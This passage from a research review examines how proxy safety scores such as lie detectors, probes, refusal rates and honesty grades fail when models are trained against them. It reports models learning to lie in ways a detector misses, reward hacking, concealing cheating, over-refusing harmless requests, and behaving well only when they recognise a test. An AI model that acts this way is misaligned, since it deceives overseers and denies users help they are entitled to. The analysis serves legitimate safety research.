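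Still, each way of predicting the breaking point requires some information about the true outcome: fitted constants, an angle, or labels for the highest-scoring answers. Small errors in that information can change the prediction a lot. If α is 1 and β is estimated at 0.10 ± 0.03, the best-of-n curve could peak anywhere between 15 and 51 nats. The claim is therefore too strong for outcomes that raters can judge reliably, but it holds for lies that raters don't recognise.

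Developers don't always need to predict when a proxy will fail, because they can save versions of the model during training, label answers from each, and go back to the best one. If they overtrain a model in testing, they can delete it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes early-stopping indicators intended to halt training before true quality collapses. An indicator that relies only on the proxy has the same weakness as the proxy, so labeled answers from the saved versions are better evidence.

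### What a validation report should state

A claim that a safety score is valid should name the optimization method and the range over which someone measured the true outcome, because results from one method and range are poor evidence for a different method or more optimization. For example, a useful claim might be that an honesty score tracked human-labelled honesty during reinforcement learning up to 8 nats of KL divergence from a named starting model, with labels collected every 2 nats. That claim would not cover a reinforcement learning run to 12 nats, or best-of-n sampling at 8 nats.

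KL divergence should not be the only measure of how far a proxy can be optimized. Gao and colleagues found that their two optimization methods differed much less in how gold scores related to proxy scores than in how gold scores related to KL divergence, so a validation report should also give the proxy score reached. A few answers can be extreme even when KL divergence is small, so the report should include labels for the highest-scoring answers as well as for a random sample. It should also give the number of comparisons used to train any learned reward model, because that number limits how far the model can be optimized.

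If the true outcome was still improving when the test ended, the developer knows only that the safe range extends at least that far. The proxy could fail with slightly more optimization.

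## Experiments that trained on lie detectors and probes

Two studies that trained models using readings of their activations had very different results. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data, and one of their models then lied in 93 percent of its answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model with probe readouts, and it then made fewer false claims. Researchers dispute whether developers should train on such signals, but the outcome depends on conditions that developers can partly control.

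### Labels from a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied a procedure that developers might adopt to save money. Careful reviewers label a small number of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a lie detector to those labels. The detector then screens the remaining answers. Careful reviewers label the ones it flags, and cheap raters label the rest.

The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each has background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts, so the researchers knew which answer was deceptive in every training example.

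The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5 percent of the examples. Its AUROC was 0.993. A threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent caught about 68 percent of lies, and one set for 1 percent caught about 91 percent. Catching more than 99 percent of lies meant flagging over 10 percent of truthful answers.

Instead of hiring raters, the researchers simulated them with fixed rewards:

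- 2 for a lie the detector misses, because cheap raters like it better than the truth
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a lie the detector flags, because a careful reviewer then rejects it

The usual preference formula turns these rewards into labels. The simulated rater prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73 percent, and a flagged lie with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12 percent. (The paper prints 5 percent for the second figure, but its formula gives 12.)

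They then trained models on the labels in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which they used with eight answers per prompt and a reward model fitted to the same labels. The table compares three of the trained models. Its third column is derived from the label probabilities above.

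| Method | Lies the detector catches | Pairs in which the label favours the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before training, the model lied in 22 percent of its answers, so two of the three trained models became more honest. The other is a clear case of the surrogate paradox. Its detector usually caught 57 percent of lies, and at that rate it would have flagged about one in eight of the original model's answers. It flagged almost none of the trained model's answers, although nearly all of them were lies.

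GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers and agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish 93 percent from 8 percent, but not 8 percent from 15 percent, especially because each figure comes from 100 prompts. The table therefore doesn't show that GRPO with a good detector is better than DPO.

### Detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

With GRPO, the amount of lying depended sharply on the detector's true-positive rate. The trained models lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when that rate was below roughly 70 to 75 percent, and were mostly honest when it was above 90 percent. One reason is that a better detector leaves fewer rewarded lies for the reward model to learn from. With about 62,000 pairs left for training, a detector that catches 95 percent of lies misses about 3,100, and one that catches 57 percent misses about 27,000.

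This explanation may be incomplete. In one variant, a reward model trained directly on the true rewards recognised about 35 percent of undetected lies when the detector's true-positive rate was 88 percent, and 55 percent when it was 70 percent. Lying rose from about 25 to 90 percent between those two points, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in recognition could account for it. The better reward model also made honesty harder to achieve overall, because the detector had to catch about 15 percentage points more lies before training produced an honest model.

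DPO was much less sensitive to the detector's quality. Lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25 percent at realistic true-positive rates. Both methods used the same labels, so the researchers attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets the model learn from its own attempts, while DPO shows it one fixed pair of responses per prompt, which makes it hard to learn how the lies the detector misses differ from those it catches.

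The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's true-positive rate was about 70 percent, GRPO models trained with a small penalty gave undetected lies about 90 percent of the time, and lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased. When the rate was about 91 percent, the penalty made much less difference. The reference model, which had learned from the chosen answers, lied at a low rate, so the penalty kept the trained models fairly honest by keeping them close to it. The penalty would not have this effect if the reference model were already deceptive.

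### Why catching most lies was not enough

A simple calculation suggests that a 57 percent detector should have been good enough. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

The truth always earns 1, so lying at random earns less on average than telling the truth once t is above one third. With t at 0.57, the average lie earned only 0.29, and the labels favoured the truthful answer in 62 percent of pairs. A model that couldn't tell which lies would pass the detector would have earned more on average by telling the truth. But the trained model mostly told lies that passed, which earned 2 each. The detector's average accuracy applied to the lies in the dataset, and the trained model's lies no longer resembled those.

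Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the same mechanism with the roles reversed. Their models solved small logic puzzles in which one verdict always earned a reward b, even when it was a bluff. The honest verdict earned r, but only if a checking program accepted the evidence given for it. If the program accepted this evidence at a rate p before training, the honest verdict earned more on average at the start of training when p·r was greater than b.

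One experiment set p·r slightly too low, at 95 percent of b. Honesty fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent in all four runs with the checker, but it collapsed in all four runs of a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random with the same average. Under the checker, better evidence brought more reward, so the model's success rate rose until honesty was the better-rewarded choice. In DolusChat, the same kind of learning favoured lying. The analogy is loose, because the checker could restore honesty only when the rewards were already close to the break-even point, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie even when they started much further from it.

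Before training on a detector, a developer needs to know how many lies it misses and whether those misses follow a pattern that the training method can learn.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend in performance with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Size could have helped or hurt, because a larger model gives a lie detector clearer activations, but a reward model built on it also needs fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

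Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters. A fixed KL penalty lets models of different sizes change by different amounts during training, so they kept adjusting the penalty to hold each model's KL divergence at about 0.15. With a detector set to catch 99 percent of the lies in the data, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers in the smallest model to 14 percent in the largest. Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar trend.

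The trend is encouraging, but one undetected lie in every seven answers is still a high rate. The researchers also refitted the detector on the trained models' activations, but in this experiment that didn't recover the lies the old detector missed. The rate of undetected lies changed no more than it did between repeated runs.

They also tested a simpler version that penalises every flagged answer without sending it to a careful reviewer. At high true-positive rates it worked about as well as the full procedure, with no statistically significant increase in lying, but its results varied a lot at lower rates. This version could penalise truthful answers that the detector wrongly flags. Cundy and Gleave had seen signs of this in a preliminary test, where lying increased again once the threshold was low enough to catch more than 90 percent of lies.

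The main weakness appeared when detectors were fitted on data from a different source than the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted detectors on MASK or on 612 simple true and false statements, then used them on DolusChat. To catch the required share of lies, these detectors had to flag an impractical number of truthful answers. A detector therefore has to be accurate on the prompts and answers used in training, and a developer can measure that only with labelled lies from that material. These experiments were designed to include 65,000 such lies.

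### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less in long factual answers. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. This is a different target from lying, because a hallucinating model may simply be wrong.

The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, pick out about 5 million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and check them by web search. It marked 23 percent as unsupported. They used these labels to fit one probe that locates claims and another that flags those likely to be false (AUROC 0.94). A third probe grades Gemma's corrections of flagged claims, and a fourth grades its retractions, each with an AUROC of 0.88.

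During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and the probes flag suspicious claims. For each flagged claim, the model writes a short passage in which it stands by the claim, corrects it or withdraws it. The researchers run that passage through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The grading probe scores the copy's activations, and that score becomes the reward if Gemma, acting as a judge, finds the passage readable and specific.

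This design is appealing because it is cheap. The researchers estimated that 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text the model writes. If the probe read the model being trained, the model could raise its reward by changing its activations without changing its text. The frozen copy prevents this, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe overrates. The design also loses much of a probe's advantage over a judge that reads the text. If training gave the model a new reason to mislead that left no trace in its text, the copy's activations would contain no sign of it. *Drop the Act* (2026) applies the same frozen-copy design to a model's written reasoning.

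### Where the 58 percent comes from

The best-known result is a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. It describes the trained model working together with the probes, which keep checking its claims as it writes. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 corrections or retractions, and the system inserts one of the best-scoring ones into the answer. The published counts, averaged over three runs, show how the reduction builds up:

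| Version | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.6 |
| Same, after subtracting claims it corrected or withdrew | 7.4 |

The trained model on its own accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the answer, which makes the model's later claims more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections' direct effect on the claims they address.

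Much of the reduction in hallucinations doesn't require training on the probes. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections into the original model's answers prevents about a quarter of its hallucinations. With the direct effect included, the original model and the probes together reduce hallucinations by about 31 percent. Training adds about 27 points to the complete system's reduction. Without the probes, the trained model's reduction is 10 percent.

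### Checks for side effects

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, so saying less may explain a little of the improvement there. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In 999 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

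Training did make the model worse in one respect. When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it more than a third of the time, but the trained model almost never did, which is unsurprising because standing by a claim earned no reward. The trained model wrongly corrected or withdrew about one true claim per answer, though the 13-point figure is net of these errors. In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction near the beginning also derailed the rest of the text.

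Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the grading probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, applying them to activations from either the trained model or the frozen copy. The results were almost the same in both cases, with about 23 percent of correctly flagged claims corrected and about 32 or 33 percent withdrawn.

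Goodfire presents this as evidence that changing a model's behaviour is far easier than changing its representations. The experiment only weakly supports this claim. The reward came from the frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations would not in itself have raised the reward. The transfer result shows that they didn't drift much by accident.

The counts also allow a rough version of Prentice's test, which asks whether the rates of false claims among flagged and unflagged claims stay the same:

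| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per answer | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| False among flagged | 90% | 88% |
| False among unflagged | 13% | 12% |

Both rates held or improved slightly, so the fall in flags didn't hide a rise in undetected errors. However, these figures come from the probe that flags claims, whose score was never the reward. The paper has no matching comparison for the two probes that the model was trained to satisfy.

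There is some evidence about optimizing those two probes harder. When the researchers used them to choose among the original model's attempts, the share of correctly flagged claims that it properly corrected or withdrew rose from 17 percent with one attempt to 34 percent with 256, and was still rising. Choosing among 256 attempts applies at most about 4.5 nats of optimization. When Gemma's written grades of its own attempts were used instead, the share with 256 attempts was only 22 percent. In an earlier version of the project, training on those written grades made the model hallucinate more. The researchers didn't repeat that run with the final method because of its cost.

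A weakness of all these results is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged whether the trained model's claims were true. If Gemini tends to accept some kind of falsehood, training could make that kind more common and the results would still show an improvement. Web search makes such errors less likely, and the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how many labels were wrong. A second judge with different weaknesses, or human fact-checkers working only on the final answers, would have made the results much stronger.

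### The two experiments as validation studies

Neither team set out to validate a surrogate in the medical sense, but each tested some of the same criteria.

| Criterion | Cundy and Gleave | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measure of the outcome | Yes: truth known from the background facts, GPT-4o checked against people | No: Gemini made the labels and judged the result |
| Proxy still accurate after training | Tested: failed with weak detectors | Tested for the flagging probe: little change |
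| Amount of optimization | Varied the KL penalty | Varied training steps and number of attempts |
| Different training methods | GRPO and DPO | One method |
| Same relationship in deployment | Assumed | Assumed |

Cundy and Gleave ran the stronger validation study, because they varied the conditions until the proxy failed and measured the outcome each time. But their setting was artificial, with simulated raters, one dataset and a detector tested on data similar to its training data. Prasad and colleagues used a more realistic task, but they repeated one successful method three times, so their results give little evidence about when that method would fail.

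The frozen copy can't explain why the results differ, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model's activations, when it labelled the data, and no training signal passed through it. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference in any simple way either. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.88 for the probes that graded Gemma's corrections, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

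The most likely explanation is that the experiments rewarded undetected falsehoods differently. On DolusChat, an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth, so training pushed the model towards lying in ways the detector missed, and the detector had to prevent this. In the hallucination experiment, a false correction that fooled the probe could receive at most the same reward as a good one. Fooling the probe was therefore advantageous only where it was easier than being right, and the general pressure was towards accuracy. This explanation remains an inference because the experiments differ in many other ways. Repeating the DolusChat runs with raters who are indifferent between the truth and an undetected lie would be an inexpensive way to test it.

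Ordinary training on human preferences may be closer to the less favourable case. Raters who can't recognise a lie will sometimes prefer it because it tells them what they hoped to hear. A developer who adds a lie detector to such training needs to estimate how often raters prefer lies, because that rate determines how accurate the detector must be.

### Training through the live model

Other experiments remove the protection of the frozen copy. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and institutes in Tübingen, researchers directly computed how to change a model's parameters to lower a probe's readout on that same model. They compared a fixed probe with one that they kept refitting as the model changed.

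The fixed probes failed as proxies. In tests on harmful requests, the probe's training loss fell to zero, but the models' answers still averaged above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment, training with refitted probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on 100 MASK prompts from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, with no loss on general benchmarks. MASK was not part of the training signal, so these gains are better evidence than a lower probe score would be. However, the researchers chose the training checkpoint with the highest MASK score, so 0.75 is probably a little too high.

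The more honest answers were coherent, and they challenged false premises or admitted what the original model had concealed. Answers to harmful requests also became less harmful, but at most 1 percent of them were explicit refusals, and many of the rest were redirections or broken text. Counting refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the improvement in harmlessness, and a harmfulness score alone would not have shown the damage to the text.

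After training, new linear probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before, when tested on examples like those used to fit them. This shows that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text, but it doesn't show that a probe would catch the lies the model still tells.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a probe to train a small model, Gemma 3 1B. In the first, they used the probe only to choose the preferred answer in each DPO pair. The share of toxic answers fell from 23 percent to 14 or 15 percent, and probes kept out of training still had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. In the second, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while applying a penalty from the probe directly to its activations. The penalty reduced the share of toxic answers only slightly,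 from 38 percent without it to 35 percent with it.

The direction of this result agrees with Cundy and Gleave's finding that fixed pairs are safer, but the evidence is weak. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and tested it on 100 prompts, too few to be confident that even the fall from 23 to 14 percent is real. They also used the same text classifier to label the data for their probes and to judge the final answers, a weakness shared with the hallucination study.

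A probe that is not used in training can remain accurate even when training goes badly. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzle settings, a probe fitted before training could still be used to identify the correct answer from the activations of models that had learned to bluff.

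## Experiments that trained on refusals and honesty scores

Refusal rates and honesty grades, like the reward from a frozen copy, depend only on the text a model writes, and that text can score well without being safer or more honest. A more basic problem with refusal rates is that refusing is often the wrong behaviour to reward.

### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to comply fully with requests they judged safe and to refuse the rest. The researchers asked one of these models, o3, about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full and recommended components when they worded the question as an engineering calculation, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. A test of only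 blunt requests would have counted that refusal as a success, although anyone who reworded the question could get the answer.

Refusal is an especially poor training target for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses and include many questions in biology and computer security. A general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help someone do harm, but training a model only to comply or refuse does not teach it to give the general answer. Its developer must either block many students and researchers or let some dangerous detail through.

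OpenAI therefore began judging the response instead of the request. Under its revised policy on illicit behaviour, the test is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

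Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models. One gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy and intermediate values for borderline ones. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, which covers doing what the user asked and offering useful alternatives. The reward is their product,

r = h · s.

Invented scores for four responses to a dual-use request show how this works:

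| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The product is low for a bare refusal and zero for a dangerous answer. But extra helpfulness can offset a minor violation, as the last row shows. To prevent this, a developer would need a safety score that falls more steeply.

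### What the controlled comparison found

To isolate the effect of the reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. One automatic grader checked the responses against OpenAI's policy and another rated their helpfulness from 1 to 4.

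Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but the researchers think this drop consists mostly of less serious failures. When the safe-completion model gave an unsafe response, the harm was usually less severe.

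The large gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that only offers safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a full point by adding safety advice to each refusal. The helpfulness averages also include only responses graded safe, and training changes which responses those are. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same cholesterol level.

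The human evaluation avoids both problems. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal model. They judged the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30 percent. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

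These reviewers' judgments are the best evidence that the training worked. The proxy was a pair of automatic scores based on OpenAI's policy, and the true outcome is useful help that doesn't enable harm. The reviewers never saw the policy, so they could have caught a model that had only learned to satisfy its wording. They were experienced in office and research work but might still have missed a dangerous technical detail. The experiment also compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much further OpenAI could optimize the reward before it failed as a proxy.

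A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 showed larger improvements, including a 9-percentage-point gain in safety on dual-use prompts. But those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the reward's effect.

### Are general answers safe?

Safe-completion training assumes that a model can make a risky answer safe by leaving out operational detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 20 models using 115 sets of prompts. Each set asks for the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and adds four rewordings of the ambiguous request.

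General answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe surprisingly often. Even without step-by-step instructions, they could explain a mechanism or point out a weak spot. Responses that changed the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Level of detail is therefore a poor proxy for safety, and a reward model that relied on it would encourage some harmful answers.

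Uppaal and colleagues also found that a model's average safety rate doesn't show how consistently safe it is. If 90 percent of responses are safe, the share of sets in which all three are safe could be anywhere from 70 percent, if the failures are spread out, to 90 percent, if they fall in the same sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often. One weakness of the benchmark is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped build it, graded the responses and was one of the models tested.

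### Excessive refusal in 2026

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as in the earlier worked example, where every added refusal was a mistake. How common this is depends heavily on the requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real users. The models refused between 2.3 and 4.3 percent of the prompts, and some of those refusals were probably justified. Beam had complied less often with harmless requests on safety-related topics, but it refused ordinary requests no more often than the other two models.

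Older tests of over-refusal are no longer very informative about the newest models. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of XSTest prompts, but between 15 and 45 percent of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer test. A developer who checked only XSTest could conclude that over-refusal had disappeared.

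Refusal rates differ most between models in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. On identical prompts, the models' overall refusal rates ranged from less than 1 percent to about 95 percent.

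To measure whether a model refuses the right requests, Weidener and colleagues used

J = refusal rate on the most dangerous targets − refusal rate on harmless targets.

A model that refuses either every prompt or none has a J of 0. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused all 15 clearly harmful control prompts on every attempt, so a test of harmful requests alone would give them the same score. But Kimi refused about 95 percent of the main prompts, which limits its J to less than 0.2. Grok had the highest J of any model, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals.

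J also has flaws as a training target. Even the tasks with the most dangerous targets come with a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't always right. J also doesn't distinguish cautious partial answers from full compliance, although nine of the 18 leading models often gave such partial answers at the most dangerous level.

A refusal may not come from the model being trained. *Door-in-the-Face* reports that Claude Opus 5 appeared to refuse 23.6 percent of the harmless prompts in a difficult version of OR-Bench, but a separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent and the model itself refused only 6.2 percent. Training the model never to refuse these prompts would lower the combined rate by only about a quarter. A developer needs to count the classifier's blocks separately before using a refusal rate to judge training.

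Refusals of harmful and harmless requests can also change independently. *BioTIER* (2026) found that most of 52 models answered more than 98 percent of harmless biology prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent. When the researchers later retested four leading models, refusals of harmful prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points in three of them, while their compliance with harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points.

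One proposed remedy for over-refusal is to reward a model's written reasoning separately from its final answer. Most reinforcement learning for safety gives both the same reward, so a model may learn to stop thinking about risky subjects. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses separate, competing rewards, and its model learned to reason about risky subjects and still give safe answers. The model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its type and size. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the models most people use.

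### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried a similar separation of rewards to make models more honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that researchers led by Joglekar in 2025 trained models to write a confession of any misbehaviour after the main answer. The model earns a reward for an honest confession regardless of how well it did the task.

A coding task shows the reason for this separation. Suppose a model passes a test by cheating and earns one point. If a single grader takes the point away when the model admits cheating, training favours concealment. If the confession has its own reward, the model keeps the point and earns more by admitting the cheating than by denying it. This reward makes cheating easier to find but doesn't discourage it, since the model still earns a point for cheating.

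In confession training, the proxy is the honesty grade, and the true outcome is whether the confession accurately describes what the model did. Researchers can measure this outcome separately with tasks in which they know the model misbehaved. OpenAI's models seldom failed to confess misbehaviour in such cases (a low false-negative rate).

A developer needs to measure false confessions as well as the false-negative rate, because a model that always confesses would have a false-negative rate of zero. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of its answers, confesses in 90 percent of those cases, and wrongly confesses in 10 percent of the others. Only about a third of its confessions would be true, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore them.

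A low error rate at the end of training also does not show that the honesty grade was accurate throughout. The grader judges whether a confession is true, and it may miss the same misbehaviour that the model leaves out. Comparing the grade with known misbehaviour in saved versions of the model would show whether this had happened. The known cases should include kinds that the grader has trouble detecting, because a model could learn to confess only what the grader would notice.

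Other work suggests that honesty learned on easy cases can carry over to other cases. *Split Personality Training* reports that another group trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them. This is better evidence of honesty than a high score on the training questions, because hidden objectives differ from the mistakes the models were trained to admit. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of added parameters, which the developer switches off while the main model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training adjusts the parameters that the model uses for everything.

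### Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A model can mislead people by answering confidently when it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has any chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

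Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still rate that answer below one with some false statements. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models answered nearly the same share correctly, but o4-mini answered 75 percent of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent wrong because it declined to answer far more often. Accuracy therefore fails Prentice's condition as a proxy for reliability, since two models with almost the same accuracy can have very different error rates.

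The obvious correction is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, so answering is worthwhile only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence. The threshold rises to 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Exam boards have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want developers to state the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

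In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision. They applied a simple fix for hallucination to four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with figures for wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

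| Model | Correct without fix | Wrong without fix | Correct with fix | Wrong with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The fix removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix improved the scores of all four models at every penalty from 0 to 9. For the penalty of 0, the researchers changed the fix so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

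This experiment shows that accuracy can favour the wrong choice, but it doesn't show how much hallucination that choice causes in practice. Nobody trained a model on either scoring rule. OpenAI also released the GPT-5 model that declined more often, despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers don't judge models by accuracy alone. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

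### Rewarding doubt can also fail

If a developer rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" during training, the size of the reward would matter a great deal. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this with a small model that was right on about 70 percent of the grade-school maths problems it answered. Ideally, such a model would decline only the problems it was likely to get wrong. But according to them, if declining earns more reward than an attempted answer does on average, updates on one problem also make the model decline others. The model ended up declining nearly everything in runs where declining earned sufficiently more than answering, but in none of the runs where answering earned more at the start.

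In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with code, rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused the opposite error. Two models had to judge whether programs were correct, and they earned a reward for reporting a bug only if they gave an input that exposed it. When the average reward for reporting a bug was three times the reward for calling a program correct, the models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs. When it was twice as large, they did about as well on correct programs as before training. The main honesty score counted only buggy programs, so a model that called every program buggy would have scored 100 percent. Bottman and Oblomkov noticed the problem because they also measured results on correct programs.

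A developer also cannot measure honesty by counting expressions of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones, and hedging distinguished wrong from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than chance. A model could easily satisfy a reward for hedging by adding "I think" to every answer, which would remove even this weak signal.

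### When a model recognizes the test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. The proxy was how often the models acted covertly in test scenarios, for example by withholding relevant information from a user. The true outcome is how often they act covertly in deployment. Covert actions fell after training, but the models also recognized more often that they were being tested, so the drop may reflect better detection of tests rather than greater honesty.

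An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell these apart from the score alone:

| | Tests recognized | Covert when recognized | Covert when not recognized | Covert overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| After, only recognition changes | 90% | 2% | 12% | 3.0% |
| After, behaviour also improves | 90% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |

The two trained models have similar scores. But if neither model ever mistakes deployment for a test, one would act covertly in 12 percent of comparable real situations and the other in 3 percent. A developer could look only at the scenarios the model didn't recognize as tests, but after training these would be a tenth of the total and probably unrepresentative. It is better to give the model the same scenario with and without the features that reveal a test, because any difference in behaviour must then come from those features.

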